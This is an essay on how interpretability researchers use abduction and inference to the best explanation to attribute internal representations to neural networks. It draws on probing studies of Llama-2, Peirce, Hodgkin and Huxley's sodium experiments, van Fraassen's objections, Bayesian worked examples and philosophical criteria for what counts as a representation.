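# Abduction and the positing of unobservable internal representations in AI research

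## Neural network states, representations and abduction

An internal representation in an artificial neural network is a state that stands for something, such as a place or an emotion, and that the network uses that way. Researchers posit such states to explain what networks do. They can read every number a network computes, but the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers must infer from evidence what the network represents. Philosophers call this abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence.

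One such claim serves as the title of a paper. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, studied Llama-2, a family of language models that Meta released in 2023. They compiled the names of 39,585 places around the world, ran each name through the model and saved the numbers that the model had computed by the end of the name. They then fitted a probe, a small separate model that predicts a property of the input from the network's internal numbers. In this case the property was latitude and longitude. On names that they had kept out of the fitting, the probe for the largest Llama-2 model reached an R² of 0.911. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for: 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average every time.)

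Gurnee and Tegmark observed that a simple formula turns the model's internal numbers into fairly accurate coordinates. From this they inferred that the model represents space. The inference goes beyond the observation, partly because, as they mention, the model need not use the information that a probe can extract.

Claims of this form have since become more common. Barenholtz (2026) lists several in *World Properties without World Models*, including work by Sofroniew and colleagues on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by Tagliabue and colleagues on a "pain axis" in 25 openly available models. He adds that related findings now come up in discussions of whether models are sentient, so the meaning of "represents" may matter a good deal.

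### Activations, layers and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then processes these lists, with each layer computing new lists from the ones it receives, and the last step turns the result into a probability for every possible next token, as the survey *The Latent Space* (2026) describes. Training fixes the numbers called weights, which stay the same for every input. The activations are the values the network computes as it processes an input, and they vary with the input, the layer and the token position.

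Suppose a very small network has a layer with three activations. Any state of that layer is a list of three numbers, or a point in a three-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. A direction in this space gives a fixed weight to each of the three numbers, which are multiplied by their weights and added together. The example below uses invented values and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8).

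| Input | Activations | 0.6 × first + 0.8 × third | Result × 12 | True latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo | (1, 2, 5.5) | 5.0 | 60 | 59.9 |
| Cairo | (3.5, −1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 30 | 30.0 |
| Nairobi | (−3.5, 4, 2.5) | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.3 |

The combination puts the cities in order from north to south, which none of the three activations does on its own, and multiplying it by 12 gives the latitude to within a fraction of a degree. This is why researchers often look at directions rather than single units. Gurnee and Tegmark's probes work the same way, except that each state in the Llama-2 models has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers instead of three.

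The toy case also shows that a good fit proves little. With three cities and three numbers per city, some direction will fit almost any set of targets, including the cities' telephone codes. Researchers therefore test probes on inputs that were not used to fit them. Success on new inputs makes an accidental fit unlikely, but it does not show what the regularity is.

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the point more generally in *Xeno-Interpretability*. They write an internal state as z = (z₁, …, zₘ), where each zᵢ is one activation, and define a property as any set of such states. "The readout exceeds 4" is a property, and so is an arbitrary set of states with nothing in common. A layer with only ten possible states would have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, such properties, almost all of them irrelevant to how the network works. Pierucci and colleagues define a representation much more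 narrowly, as a structure that varies reliably with some regularity and also plays a part in what the network computes. Others use different criteria, but hardly anyone thinks a property counts as a representation just because it can be defined.

### Vehicle and content

Discussions of neural networks easily confuse a representation's vehicle with its content. The vehicle is the internal state that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a paper map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. The essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* uses these terms, borrowed from the philosophy of cognitive science, to distinguish the two.

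A network that sorts photographs of animals might represent dog heads, curves or fur. These contents are things in the photographed world, while the vehicles that represent them are inside the network, such as the activation of a particular unit or a direction or region in activation space. One can therefore ask how the network represents fur (by one unit or by a pattern across many, and at which layer) without having settled whether it represents fur at all. One can also be right about the vehicle and wrong about the content. For example, activations along a certain direction might be high for every dog in the test set. The direction is real, and anyone can measure it again, but it may represent dogs or anything that looks fluffy. If the test photographs contain no fluffy rugs, the measurements fit both interpretations equally well.

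Interpretability researchers constantly use the word "feature", which hides this difference. The essay collects examples from two influential papers. In 2020, Olah and colleagues wrote that weights connect features, which puts features inside the network, but they also wrote of neurons that recognise dog-related features such as heads, which puts features in the picture. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues mostly used the word for visible properties such as the colour red, and sometimes for neurons or directions. The two usages are closely linked, and a reader can often tell from context which one a writer means. The ambiguity becomes a problem when a paper shows that a feature exists inside the network and then reports it under a name that belongs to a feature of the input.

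### In what sense a representation is unobservable

Philosophers of science usually reserve the word "unobservable" for things such as electrons, which nobody can perceive directly. Researchers can inspect every part of a neural network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, stress that researchers know every weight in advance, measure without error, can repeat an experiment perfectly and can alter the network at any point. (Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain what a network does by its internal causal workings.) Even so, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the variables that matter in a network's computation as "unseen entities that we must posit", and compare them to subatomic particles.

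The comparison holds only in part. A physicist who posits a particle lacks measurements that a better instrument may one day supply. This is roughly what happened with Neptune, a stock example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011). Two astronomers inferred an eighth planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and observers found it not long afterwards. No instrument could do the same for the toy network, because its activations are already fully observable. Its third activation for Oslo is 5.5, and measuring that number more precisely would not show whether it represents latitude. According to *Probing the Latent World* (2026), internal states "carry no built-in semantic vocabulary". We cannot observe that the number represents something, or what it represents, because representation depends on how the number relates to the world and how the rest of the network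 uses it.

Gurnee and Tegmark describe a rival explanation of their own result. Suppose that Llama-2 had no map, only a separate yes-or-no direction for each country: in France or not, in Kenya or not. A probe could add up these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude, and put every place near the middle of the right country. The plot would look like a map of the world, but its geometry would come from the coordinates the researchers used to fit the probe. The model itself would represent only which country a place is in. A calculation by Barenholtz makes this explanation plausible. Guessing the average position of each place's true country, with no other information, gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude on the same data, higher than the probes on Llama-2 achieved. Gurnee and Tegmark ran further tests with whole countries left out of the fitting. They took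 the results as weak evidence for a real spatial representation, but conceded that a hierarchy of yes-or-no directions could still explain them.

Thomson and Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists who record from single cells observe neural representations rather than infer them. In *The Evidence for Representations*, the philosopher Aizawa doubts this, using the brain's place cells as his example. In 1948 Edward Tolman posited "cognitive maps" to explain how rats find their way through mazes, and in 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky recorded from cells in the rat hippocampus that they took to represent the animal's position and orientation. Aizawa suggests that reaching this conclusion may require two inferences, the first from the trace on the measuring device to the cell's firing rate, and the second from the correlation between firing rate and position to the claim that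 the cell represents position. Researchers studying artificial networks don't need the first inference, because they can read activations exactly, but they still need the second to establish what an activation represents.

### Peirce's schema

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who coined the word "abduction", tied it to surprise. In *Lowell Lecture VII (1903)* he describes a person going about with expectations. A phenomenon that meets them teaches nothing new. One that upsets them creates a need for some new idea that will fit the surprise to past experience, and abduction is his name for the reasoning by which people come to set up a hypothesis for that purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema, which runs in substance:

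- Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
- If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
- So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

For Llama-2, C is the fact that coordinates can be computed from the activations of a model trained only to predict the next token, and A is the hypothesis that the model represents where places are. If A is true, the probe's success is unsurprising, so there is reason to suspect that A is true. "Suspect" is the right word because, in Peirce's mature view, abduction only proposes a hypothesis. Deduction then derives its consequences, and induction tests them against experience.

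The three kinds of inference are easy to tell apart in this example. Given the weights and an input, a researcher can work out the activations with certainty. This is deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. The researcher uses induction, which relies only on observed frequencies, when a probe does well on several thousand unseen place names and they expect it to do about as well on the next thousand. Neither deduction nor induction is enough to infer representations from activations. That inference also needs a premise about what would explain the probe's success, and this appeal to explanation distinguishes abduction from the other two.

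A new premise can undermine an abductive or inductive conclusion even when all the old premises remain true, which cannot happen in deduction. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim and Harry ended their friendship after a row but have now been seen jogging together, which suggests that they have made up. The jogging is weaker evidence of this if they turn out to be former business partners who still have money matters to settle. Barenholtz's main experiment similarly weakens the claim about space. He replaced Llama-2's activations with static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near which others, so no network processed the place names. He could still predict coordinates with an R² between 0.50 and 0.59. The original measurements stand, and Llama-2 does considerably better than the word vectors, but associations between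 words account for a good share of what had seemed to require a map. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models have no internal model of the world, and his results would not support that conclusion.

Peirce also thought of abduction as the source of new ideas, but Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise of Peirce's schema, so whoever reasons this way must have thought of it beforehand. A researcher can use the schema to judge that an idea deserves a test, but not to come up with the idea. Probing studies also require the idea in advance. Gurnee and Tegmark already had latitude and longitude before they fitted anything, because a probe needs labels to fit.

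### Abduction and inference to the best explanation

Many philosophers now use "abduction" and "inference to the best explanation" interchangeably, but Aizawa usefully distinguishes them. Abduction, as he understands it, is inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. Inference to the best explanation is also meant to provide a way to choose among several hypotheses that explain the same evidence. Peirce had no account of how to make that choice, and his writings on abduction never mention a best explanation. The usual textbook rule is to infer that the candidate hypothesis that best explains the evidence is true. This rule has well-known defects, the most obvious being that the best of the candidates considered may still be false.

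The claim that Llama-2 represents space easily meets the weaker standard, because it would explain the probe's success and is therefore worth pursuing. But so are the hypotheses that the model represents only countries, or that it has learned which words tend to appear near which place names, since each would explain much of the same result. To conclude that the spatial hypothesis is true, a researcher has to show that it explains the evidence better than its rivals do, and say what "better" means. Papers that claim a network represents something often show only that the hypothesis is worth pursuing, when their claim requires showing that it is the best explanation.

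Even the stronger inference is disputed. It concludes that something unobservable exists because its existence would explain what people can observe, and philosophers have argued for decades about when, if ever, such reasoning is justified. Also, until it is clear what a state must do to count as representing something, nobody can say which evidence would support the claim that it does. A probe's accuracy might be nearly sufficient evidence under a loose definition but almost irrelevant under a strict one.

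Another question is whether an inferred state must match a category that people already have, as latitude, pain and fur do. Pierucci and colleagues think researchers may find familiar categories as much because of their methods as because of the networks, since they mostly start with a human concept and then look for it. They separate identification, which is reliably locating and manipulating an internal state, from interpretation, which is saying in human terms what the state represents. On their view, identification could succeed where interpretation fails, so researchers might know where a state occurs, when it is active and what changes when they alter it, but have no word for what it represents. They accept that whether trained models contain such states is an empirical question.

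## When explanatory success counts as evidence for a hidden entity

A hypothesis can explain a result and still be false. In the eighteenth century, Antoine Lavoisier explained why burning objects go out in a vacuum by proposing that they combine with oxygen, which a vacuum lacks. Chemists who believed that burning objects give off a substance called phlogiston could explain it too, by saying that a vacuum has no air to absorb the phlogiston. Dellsén (2024), in *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, uses this case to show that Peirce's schema can support two hypotheses that contradict each other.

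### Harman and Lipton on the best explanation

Gilbert Harman named "inference to the best explanation" in a 1965 paper. He thought people presumably judge which of several competing hypotheses explains the evidence best by considering which is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more and which is less ad hoc (less tailored to the evidence already in hand). He said he would not try to explain the exact nature of these considerations.

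The comparison still improves on the hypothetico-deductive model, in which a hypothesis is confirmed when observable consequences deduced from it turn out to be correct. If a theory implies certain results, so does the same theory with any other claim added, such as that the moon is hollow. Under this model, the padded theory is confirmed too, while Harman's rule can be used to reject it as needlessly complicated. Dellsén adds that the model has trouble with theories that only assign probabilities. Suppose one geological theory gives an earthquake next week a probability of 0.1% and its rivals give it less than 0.00001%. If the earthquake happens, it supports the first theory, although nobody could have deduced it from that theory. Hypotheses about neural networks are often like this. The claim that Llama-2 represents space does not imply that a probe will reach any particular accuracy.

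Peter Lipton, who developed Harman's idea in his book *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991), distinguished two senses of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one that is most probable given the evidence, and the loveliest is the one that would, if true, provide the most understanding. Opium almost certainly puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but this explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory may explain many otherwise unrelated facts and still be very improbable. A rule of inferring the likeliest explanation would not help people, since they would have to know which explanation was most probable before they could apply it. Lipton therefore argued that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

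The same tension arises with neural networks. "Llama-2 contains some information from which a probe can recover coordinates" is very likely true but explains little. "Llama-2 has a map" would explain more if true, but it is a stronger claim and so could be wrong in more ways.

Lipton also thought that scientists often explain contrasts. Ignaz Semmelweis wanted to know why women in one Vienna maternity clinic died of childbed fever much more often than women in another, so he looked for differences between the two clinics. Researchers create such a contrast in a controlled experiment by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

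### Hodgkin and Huxley's sodium hypothesis

An axon is the long fibre that carries a nerve cell's signals. At rest, the inside of a squid's giant axon is about 65 millivolts negative relative to the outside, and during a signal the voltage rises sharply and falls back within milliseconds. Julius Bernstein proposed in 1902 that the resting membrane lets potassium ions through selectively, and that during a signal it briefly breaks down and lets all ions through. If so, the voltage should rise to about zero. When Alan Hodgkin measured it in 1939, it rose well past zero. Aizawa (2025), in *The Scientific Interpretation of Experimental Results*, points out that Hodgkin took this as evidence against Bernstein's hypothesis before he had an alternative. Hodgkin later came to think that sodium ions, which are more concentrated outside the axon, flow in and drive the voltage up. In January 1947 he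 lowered the sodium concentration around an axon, and the voltage no longer rose as far past zero.

For a closer test, he and Andrew Huxley used a voltage clamp, an amplifier that holds the membrane at a chosen voltage by supplying the necessary current. The Physiological Society's *A companion guide to the Hodgkin-Huxley papers* (2022) explains that this current matches the current crossing the membrane. When they raised the voltage by 65 millivolts, a brief inward current gave way to a sustained outward one. The amplifier could not show which ions carried either current. They hypothesized that sodium ions entering the axon carried the early inward current.

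In *Currents carried by sodium and potassium ions through the membrane*, Hodgkin and Huxley (1952) replaced the sodium in the sea water around an axon with choline, an ion that cannot cross the membrane by sodium's route. The inward current disappeared at every voltage they tested, while the later outward current became smaller but kept its shape. When they returned the axon to ordinary sea water, the inward current came back.

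The hypothesis also explains why the early current changes direction. The difference in concentration pushes sodium into the axon, while a positive voltage inside pushes it out. At one particular voltage, the sodium potential, these forces balance:

sodium potential ≈ 58 mV × log₁₀ (sodium outside ÷ sodium inside)

With typical concentrations of 450 millimoles per litre outside and 72 inside, this comes to about 46 millivolts. The early current should flow inward below that voltage and outward above it. In the records that the Physiological Society describes, the current reversed at about 40 millivolts in one case and 52 in another.

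Hodgkin and Huxley could not check the formula directly, because measuring the sodium inside an axon would have destroyed the axon. Instead, they compared the same axon in two solutions with different sodium concentrations. If the sodium outside falls to a tenth of its normal level, the formula gives a sodium potential lower by 58 × log₁₀ 10, or 58 millivolts (slightly less in the cold baths they used), whatever the concentration inside. At 30% of the normal level, the drop is about 30 millivolts. The measured shifts agreed well with the calculated ones.

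Together these experiments counted against several other explanations of the early current:

| Rival explanation | What it would lead one to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The membrane lets every ion through | The current reverses near zero | It reversed well above zero |
| Some other ion carries the current | The current survives without sodium outside | The inward current disappeared |
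| The choline solution damaged the axon | The current stays lost in normal sea water | It came back |
| Sodium outside merely opens a path for another ion | No early current at all without it | An early outward current remained at all but the smallest voltage steps |

The sodium hypothesis predicts the outward current in the last row, since the axon still has sodium inside that can flow out. Richard Keynes had also gathered evidence by another method, following radioactive sodium and potassium across nerve membranes. His measurements left no doubt about which ions moved, but they were far too slow to show when. The electrical measurements could show the timing but left some doubt about which ions were moving.

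### Aizawa's compositional abduction

Aizawa calls this kind of reasoning compositional abduction. It explains a particular result, such as the current in one axon on one afternoon in 1949, by the activity of a thing's parts. The movement of the sodium ions is the inward current, not a separate event that causes it. Aizawa argues that a hypothesis gains support when it explains a result in this way, and loses support when it fails to explain a result that it should. A scientist can make either judgment without having eliminated every rival hypothesis, which inference to the best explanation is usually taken to require.

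This account fits what Hodgkin did in 1939, when he had reason to doubt Bernstein but no settled alternative. It also fits much interpretability research, in which one experiment rarely decides anything. But the account leaves open how much support is enough to accept a hypothesis, and the sodium hypothesis would have been much less convincing without the experiments that gave evidence against its rivals.

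The example applies only partly to neural networks. A researcher who claims that certain units together produce an output is explaining the activity of a whole by the activity of its parts, as Hodgkin and Huxley did. A claim that units in Llama-2 represent latitude is different, because latitude is not a part of the network. The sodium case is therefore a better model for inferring a representation's vehicle (the units that carry it) than its content (what it represents).

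### Van Fraassen's objections and the replies

Bas van Fraassen denies that explanatory success is a reason to believe in unobservable things. In *The Scientific Image* (1980) he argued that scientists can accept a theory while believing only its claims about observable things and remaining agnostic about the rest. For example, they could use the sodium hypothesis to predict currents without believing that sodium ions exist. Part of the case for agnosticism is underdetermination, where the available evidence fits two or more incompatible hypotheses equally well. If no observation could favour one of them over the others, van Fraassen sees no reason to believe any of them.

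The usual reply is that hypotheses with the same predictions may still differ as explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's ether theory, where most philosophers think relativity is the better explanation, largely because it doesn't require an ether. Van Fraassen can reject this reply because it assumes that a better explanation is more likely to be true, which he disputes. Someone similarly agnostic about networks could agree with a believer in an internal map about every probe result, yet treat "Llama-2 represents space" as a convenient summary of those results.

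Van Fraassen also argued that better explanations carry more information and that more informative theories are less likely to be true. This is right when one theory adds a claim to another. For example, "Llama-2 has a map and uses it" cannot be more probable than "Llama-2 has a map". But most rival hypotheses do not differ only by an added claim, and in those cases the argument does not show which is more probable.

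Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection is that Harman's rule can compare only the explanations someone has thought of, and the best of these may be false because nobody has thought of the true one. The rule would be reliable only if people had a special talent for including the best possible explanation among their candidates, which he found implausible. A researcher who compares only "the network has a map" with "the probe succeeded by chance" will choose the map whenever the probe does well, even if the network has no map. The objection does not depend on general doubts about unobservable things.

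Philosophers have answered this in several ways:

- Lipton suggested adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", so that the list must include the truth. The drawback is that "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so there is no good way to judge how well it explains anything.
- Alan Musgrave and Lipton proposed that the best explanation must also be good enough in its own right. This would stop people from accepting the least bad of several poor explanations, but nobody has a satisfactory test of "good enough".
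- Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than the other candidates, people may infer only that it is closer to the truth than they are.

Lipton also attacked the objection's own assumptions. Van Fraassen granted, for the sake of argument, that scientists can rank the theories they have. Lipton replied that they rank theories using background theories, so their rankings would be unreliable unless those background theories were roughly true. Earlier scientists had to think of those theories too, so if the rankings are reliable, scientists must be fairly good at including the truth among their candidates.

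That is a reasonable defence of a mature science, but it works less well for a young one. Interpretability researchers have few established theories of how networks work to help them rank explanations, so Kuipers's modest conclusion suits most of their results better. A researcher who has ruled out memorisation can say that the representation hypothesis is the better explanation of the two, but not yet that it is true.

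### A Bayesian example

The bad-lot objection is easier to see with numbers. Bayesians assign each hypothesis a prior, its probability before the new evidence. They multiply each prior by the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, then rescale the results to add up to 1. Each rescaled figure is a posterior, the hypothesis's probability after the evidence.

All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that a network has learned to give the distance between pairs of cities and also does well on pairs that were not in its training data. A researcher considers two hypotheses. According to the first, the network represents where each city is and works out the distance. According to the second, it has memorised its training pairs in a look-up table, which retrieves stored answers instead of computing them. She gives representation a prior of 0.2 and memorisation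 0.8. Success on new pairs has a likelihood of 0.9 under representation and only 0.05 under memorisation, so the posterior for representation is

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.18 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 0.82

Suppose she has overlooked a third possibility, that the network may store only which region each city is in and the typical distance between any two regions. This would also give good answers for new pairs. Giving this hypothesis a likelihood of 0.9 and moving 0.2 of the prior to it from memorisation changes the result considerably.

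| Hypothesis | Likelihood | Prior (two hypotheses) | Posterior | Prior (three hypotheses) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation of each city's position | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.2 | 0.46 |
| Memorisation | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Regions and typical distances | 0.9 | not considered | – | 0.2 | 0.46 |

The evidence still counts strongly against memorisation, but it does not distinguish the other two hypotheses, and more evidence of the same kind would not help. After a second, independent success with the same likelihoods, the researcher who had considered only two hypotheses would put the probability of representation at 0.99. If she had considered all three, she would put it just under 0.50, and no number of such successes could raise it above 0.50. She needs a different test, such as asking about two cities in the same region, where the regional hypothesis predicts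 much worse answers.

A catch-all hypothesis is hard to use. Suppose, with the same numbers, that she reserves 0.2 of the prior for "something else" instead of naming the regional hypothesis. She cannot say how probable success would be if something else were true. The posterior for representation is 0.86 if that likelihood is 0 and 0.44 if it is 1. The catch-all makes her uncertainty explicit but does not reduce it.

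Bayes's rule has no term for explanation, and philosophers disagree about whether explanation should play a part in Bayesian reasoning. Lipton thought that people could use explanatory considerations to set their priors, and their likelihoods where the likelihoods are not obvious. But someone who sees no link between explanation and truth can set different priors without breaking any rule of probability. Van Fraassen objected to going further and giving good explanations extra probability beyond what Bayes's rule allows, because anyone who does this may accept a series of bets that together guarantee a loss. Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that such a loss might be worth accepting for some other benefit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some later work suggests that rules that give good explanations extra probability can reach a high probability for the true hypothesis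 sooner.

Aizawa finds a Bayesian account of Hodgkin's reasoning implausible because Hodgkin never wrote about revising a prior. That is a fair point about how Hodgkin thought, but it does not show that his conclusions conflicted with probability theory. Dellsén favours a hybrid view, in which comparing explanations lets people approximate probabilistic reasoning that they could not carry out exactly.

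### Ranking explanations of networks by their virtues

Harman left open what makes one explanation better than another. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to answer this for mechanistic interpretability, where researchers sometimes produce incompatible explanations of the same network. They first require an explanation to be about the model itself, refer to real things inside it, trace a causal chain step by step and make testable predictions. They then compare the explanations that meet these requirements by their "explanatory virtues", drawn from several traditions in the philosophy of science.

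| Virtue | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How probable the observed data are if the explanation is true |
| Precision | How narrowly the explanation limits what could be observed |
| Prior | How probable the explanation is given background theory |
| Descriptiveness and power | How well it handles observations one at a time (descriptiveness for actual data, power for possible data) |
| Co-explanation and unification | How much better it handles observations together than separately (again for actual and possible data) |
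| Consistency | Whether it is free of contradictions |
| Simplicity | How few entities, or how little information, it needs |
| Fruitfulness | How well it predicts data that were not available when someone proposed it |
| Falsifiability | Whether it makes predictions that could fail |
| Hard-to-varyness | Whether small changes would make it worse |
| Nomologicity | Whether it appeals to general laws |

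Co-explanation, perhaps the least familiar of these, measures how strongly an explanation connects results. Suppose an explanation gives each of two results a probability of 0.5. If the results were independent, the probability of both would be 0.25. If the explanation instead gives both together a probability of 0.4, co-explanation is the logarithm of 0.4 ÷ 0.25.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. They take hard-to-varyness from the physicist David Deutsch and call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score, defined as log(accuracy) − complexity. Suppose that a direction said to represent latitude gives the wrong values for islands, and a researcher changes the claim to "latitude, except for islands". The new version fits the data better but is more complicated.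 If the gain in accuracy outweighs the added complexity, the original was not hard to vary, and the researcher should prefer the new version. Otherwise, the exception is just a patch that does not raise the score.

The list is a useful checklist, but adding up the virtues would count some evidence twice. Accuracy is the Bayesian likelihood. Precision is useful before the data are in, because an explanation that rules out more outcomes can assign a higher probability to the remaining outcomes. Once the data are in, the explanation's accuracy already reflects that advantage. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that the virtues overlap and sometimes conflict, but they do not say how much weight each should get, so two researchers could agree on every score and still prefer different explanations.

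### Whether simplicity or familiarity is a sign of truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define explanatory virtues as properties that reliably indicate truth. Whether simplicity is such a property depends partly on how one measures it. They describe three measures: parsimony, the number of things an explanation posits; conciseness, the length of its description in bits; and complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it.

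Different measures of simplicity can favour different hypotheses about how Llama-2 represents places. A map needs two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude, while the rival hypothesis needs about 200, one for each country, so the map is more parsimonious. But the model would have to store about 23 bits per place for a latitude and longitude to the nearest tenth of a degree, and only about 8 bits for a country label. By that measure the country hypothesis is simpler, although less exact. Someone who says that the map is the simplest explanation has to say which measure they mean and why explanations that are simpler by that measure are more likely to be true.

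There is a good argument for preferring simple models in one special case, when the goal is prediction. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober argued in 1994 that, other things being equal, models with fewer adjustable parameters tend to predict new data better because they are less able to fit the noise in old data. This does not show that a network works in a simple way, since training selects for low error and a large network can implement a complicated solution.

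Hodgkin and Huxley used simplicity more cautiously, as a reason to try assumptions rather than to believe them. To separate the sodium and potassium currents, they assumed that diluting the external sodium left the potassium current unchanged and multiplied the sodium current by a constant, k. If the total current is I in sea water and I′ in the diluted solution, the sodium current in sea water is (I − I′) ÷ (1 − k). They tried these assumptions first because they were the simplest available and did not conflict with any results so far, but said that only the consistency of the results that followed could justify them. One check was that the potassium currents they calculated had the same general shape at every voltage, including the sodium potential, where there was no sodium current to remove.

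Experiments on how people reason also give reason for caution. Tania Lombrozo (2007) found that people sometimes greatly overrated the probability of simpler explanations. But in experiments by Igor Douven and Jonah Schupbach, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to judge probabilities more accurately. Favoring good explanations may help on the whole, even if people often carry it too far.

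Familiarity to humans is not on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's list, and it is less plausible than simplicity as a sign of truth. In their companion paper, they propose the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise to new data. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if this conjecture is true, which is a reason to hope that it is true but not evidence for it. Even if it is true, people can come to understand unfamiliar things, so it does not imply that networks use concepts people already have. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans.

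In some cases, a category's familiarity might still reasonably raise the prior probability that a model represents it. Human writing contains many sentences about countries, emotions and animals, and it would be surprising if none of these categories helped a model trained on that writing to predict the next word. The argument is weaker for a network trained on protein structures or on games of Go against itself. Even for language models, it supports only the expectation that some familiar categories will be represented, and a researcher still needs evidence that a particular direction represents a particular category. Pierucci and colleagues' worry about starting from human concepts is also a version of the bad-lot problem.

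## What it takes for an internal state to represent something

Before researchers can weigh the claim that Llama-2 represents latitude against rival claims, they need to know what would make it true. Everyday usage in machine learning is little help, because people in the field often use "representation" as a synonym for "intermediate activation" (Harding 2023, *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*). In that sense, every state between a network's input and output is a representation, whatever it does.

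The philosopher William Ramsey objected to this usage in 2017, arguing that if a state counts as a representation whenever it is causally relevant to a system's processing, the theory that minds work by representing things becomes "utterly vacuous". Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, takes up this objection and looks for a definition that avoids it. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, similarly considers it trivial that networks have representations if "representations" only means mechanisms with identifiable effects on behaviour.

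Harding uses an invented example to show why researchers need more than this. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it treated "waltzes" as a verb. The suggestion might be false, but if true it would explain the mistake. BERT computes some activations for "waltzes" whether it gets the sentence right or wrong, so that fact doesn't explain the mistake.

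### Harding's and Yetman's conditions

Harding considers a network performing a task, which she treats as a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The candidate vehicle is the pattern of activations at one place in the network across all those inputs. She proposes three criteria for saying that the pattern represents a property:

- Information: the pattern carries information about the property.
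- Use: the network uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong for some input.

She takes these from conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse, and offers them as building blocks for a theory rather than as a strict definition. Yetman proposes four conditions under which an internal state R of a system represents a feature z, where "feature" means the content, the thing represented:

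- Information: R carries information about z.
- Exploitability: the system can exploit that information, by letting its z-related behaviour depend on R in a way that suits what R is about.
- Behaviour: exploiting the information enables robust z-related behaviour, meaning behaviour that small changes in circumstances do not upset.
- Role: R plays a causal part in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

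Yetman claims that the four conditions are jointly sufficient and takes no position on whether each is necessary. For example, someone who navigates with a map of Toronto exploits its information about the streets, while someone who soaks up spilled milk with it uses the map but not the information. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but it does not represent the ink, because its owner does nothing that has to do with ink. Ramsey's complaint therefore does not apply to these conditions, because a state can affect what a system does and still fail them.

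Robust behaviour matters to Yetman because it is what representations are supposed to explain. In an example from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, a squirrel keeps reaching a bird feeder under changing conditions. If the squirrel represents its goal and the space around it, one explanation covers every route. An explanation in terms of nerves and muscles would differ from route to route. (Yetman also appeals to robust behaviour in arguing that language models are more than look-up tables.)

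Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2 bear directly on only the first condition in each list. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same distinction when discussing the hypothesis that networks encode features as directions. It asks researchers to specify whether they are claiming that a feature becomes decodable from a model's activations or that the rest of the computation uses it.

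### Mutual information

Harding and Yetman both define information as mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The formula is

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R|z)

H(R) is the entropy of R, the average uncertainty about its value. H(R|z) is the average uncertainty that remains once z is known. Both are measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

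Suppose that a network processes 1,000 photographs, half of which show a dog, and that one on-or-off internal state matches the presence or absence of a dog in 90% of them.

| | State on | State off |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 450 | 50 |
| No dog | 50 | 450 |

The state is on for half of the photographs, so H(R) is 1 bit. For someone who knows whether there is a dog, the state takes the matching value with probability 0.9 and the other value with probability 0.1, so

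H(R|z) = −(0.9 × log₂ 0.9) − (0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.14 + 0.33 = 0.47 bits

The mutual information is therefore 1 − 0.47, or about 0.53 bits. The rate of agreement alone does not determine this figure. If 90% of the photographs showed dogs, a state that was always on would also agree 90% of the time, but it would carry no information because it never varies.

A state with 0.53 bits of information about dogs may still not represent them. Mutual information is symmetric, as Yetman points out, so dogs carry as much information about the state as the state does about dogs, yet nobody thinks that dogs represent activations. The mutual information would also stay the same if someone cut every connection leading out of the unit, even though the network could then no longer use the state. The network computes all its activations from the photograph's pixels, and computation cannot add information about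 what the photograph shows, so the pixels carry at least as much information about dogs as any later state does. If information were enough for representation, no later state would represent dogs better than the pixels do.

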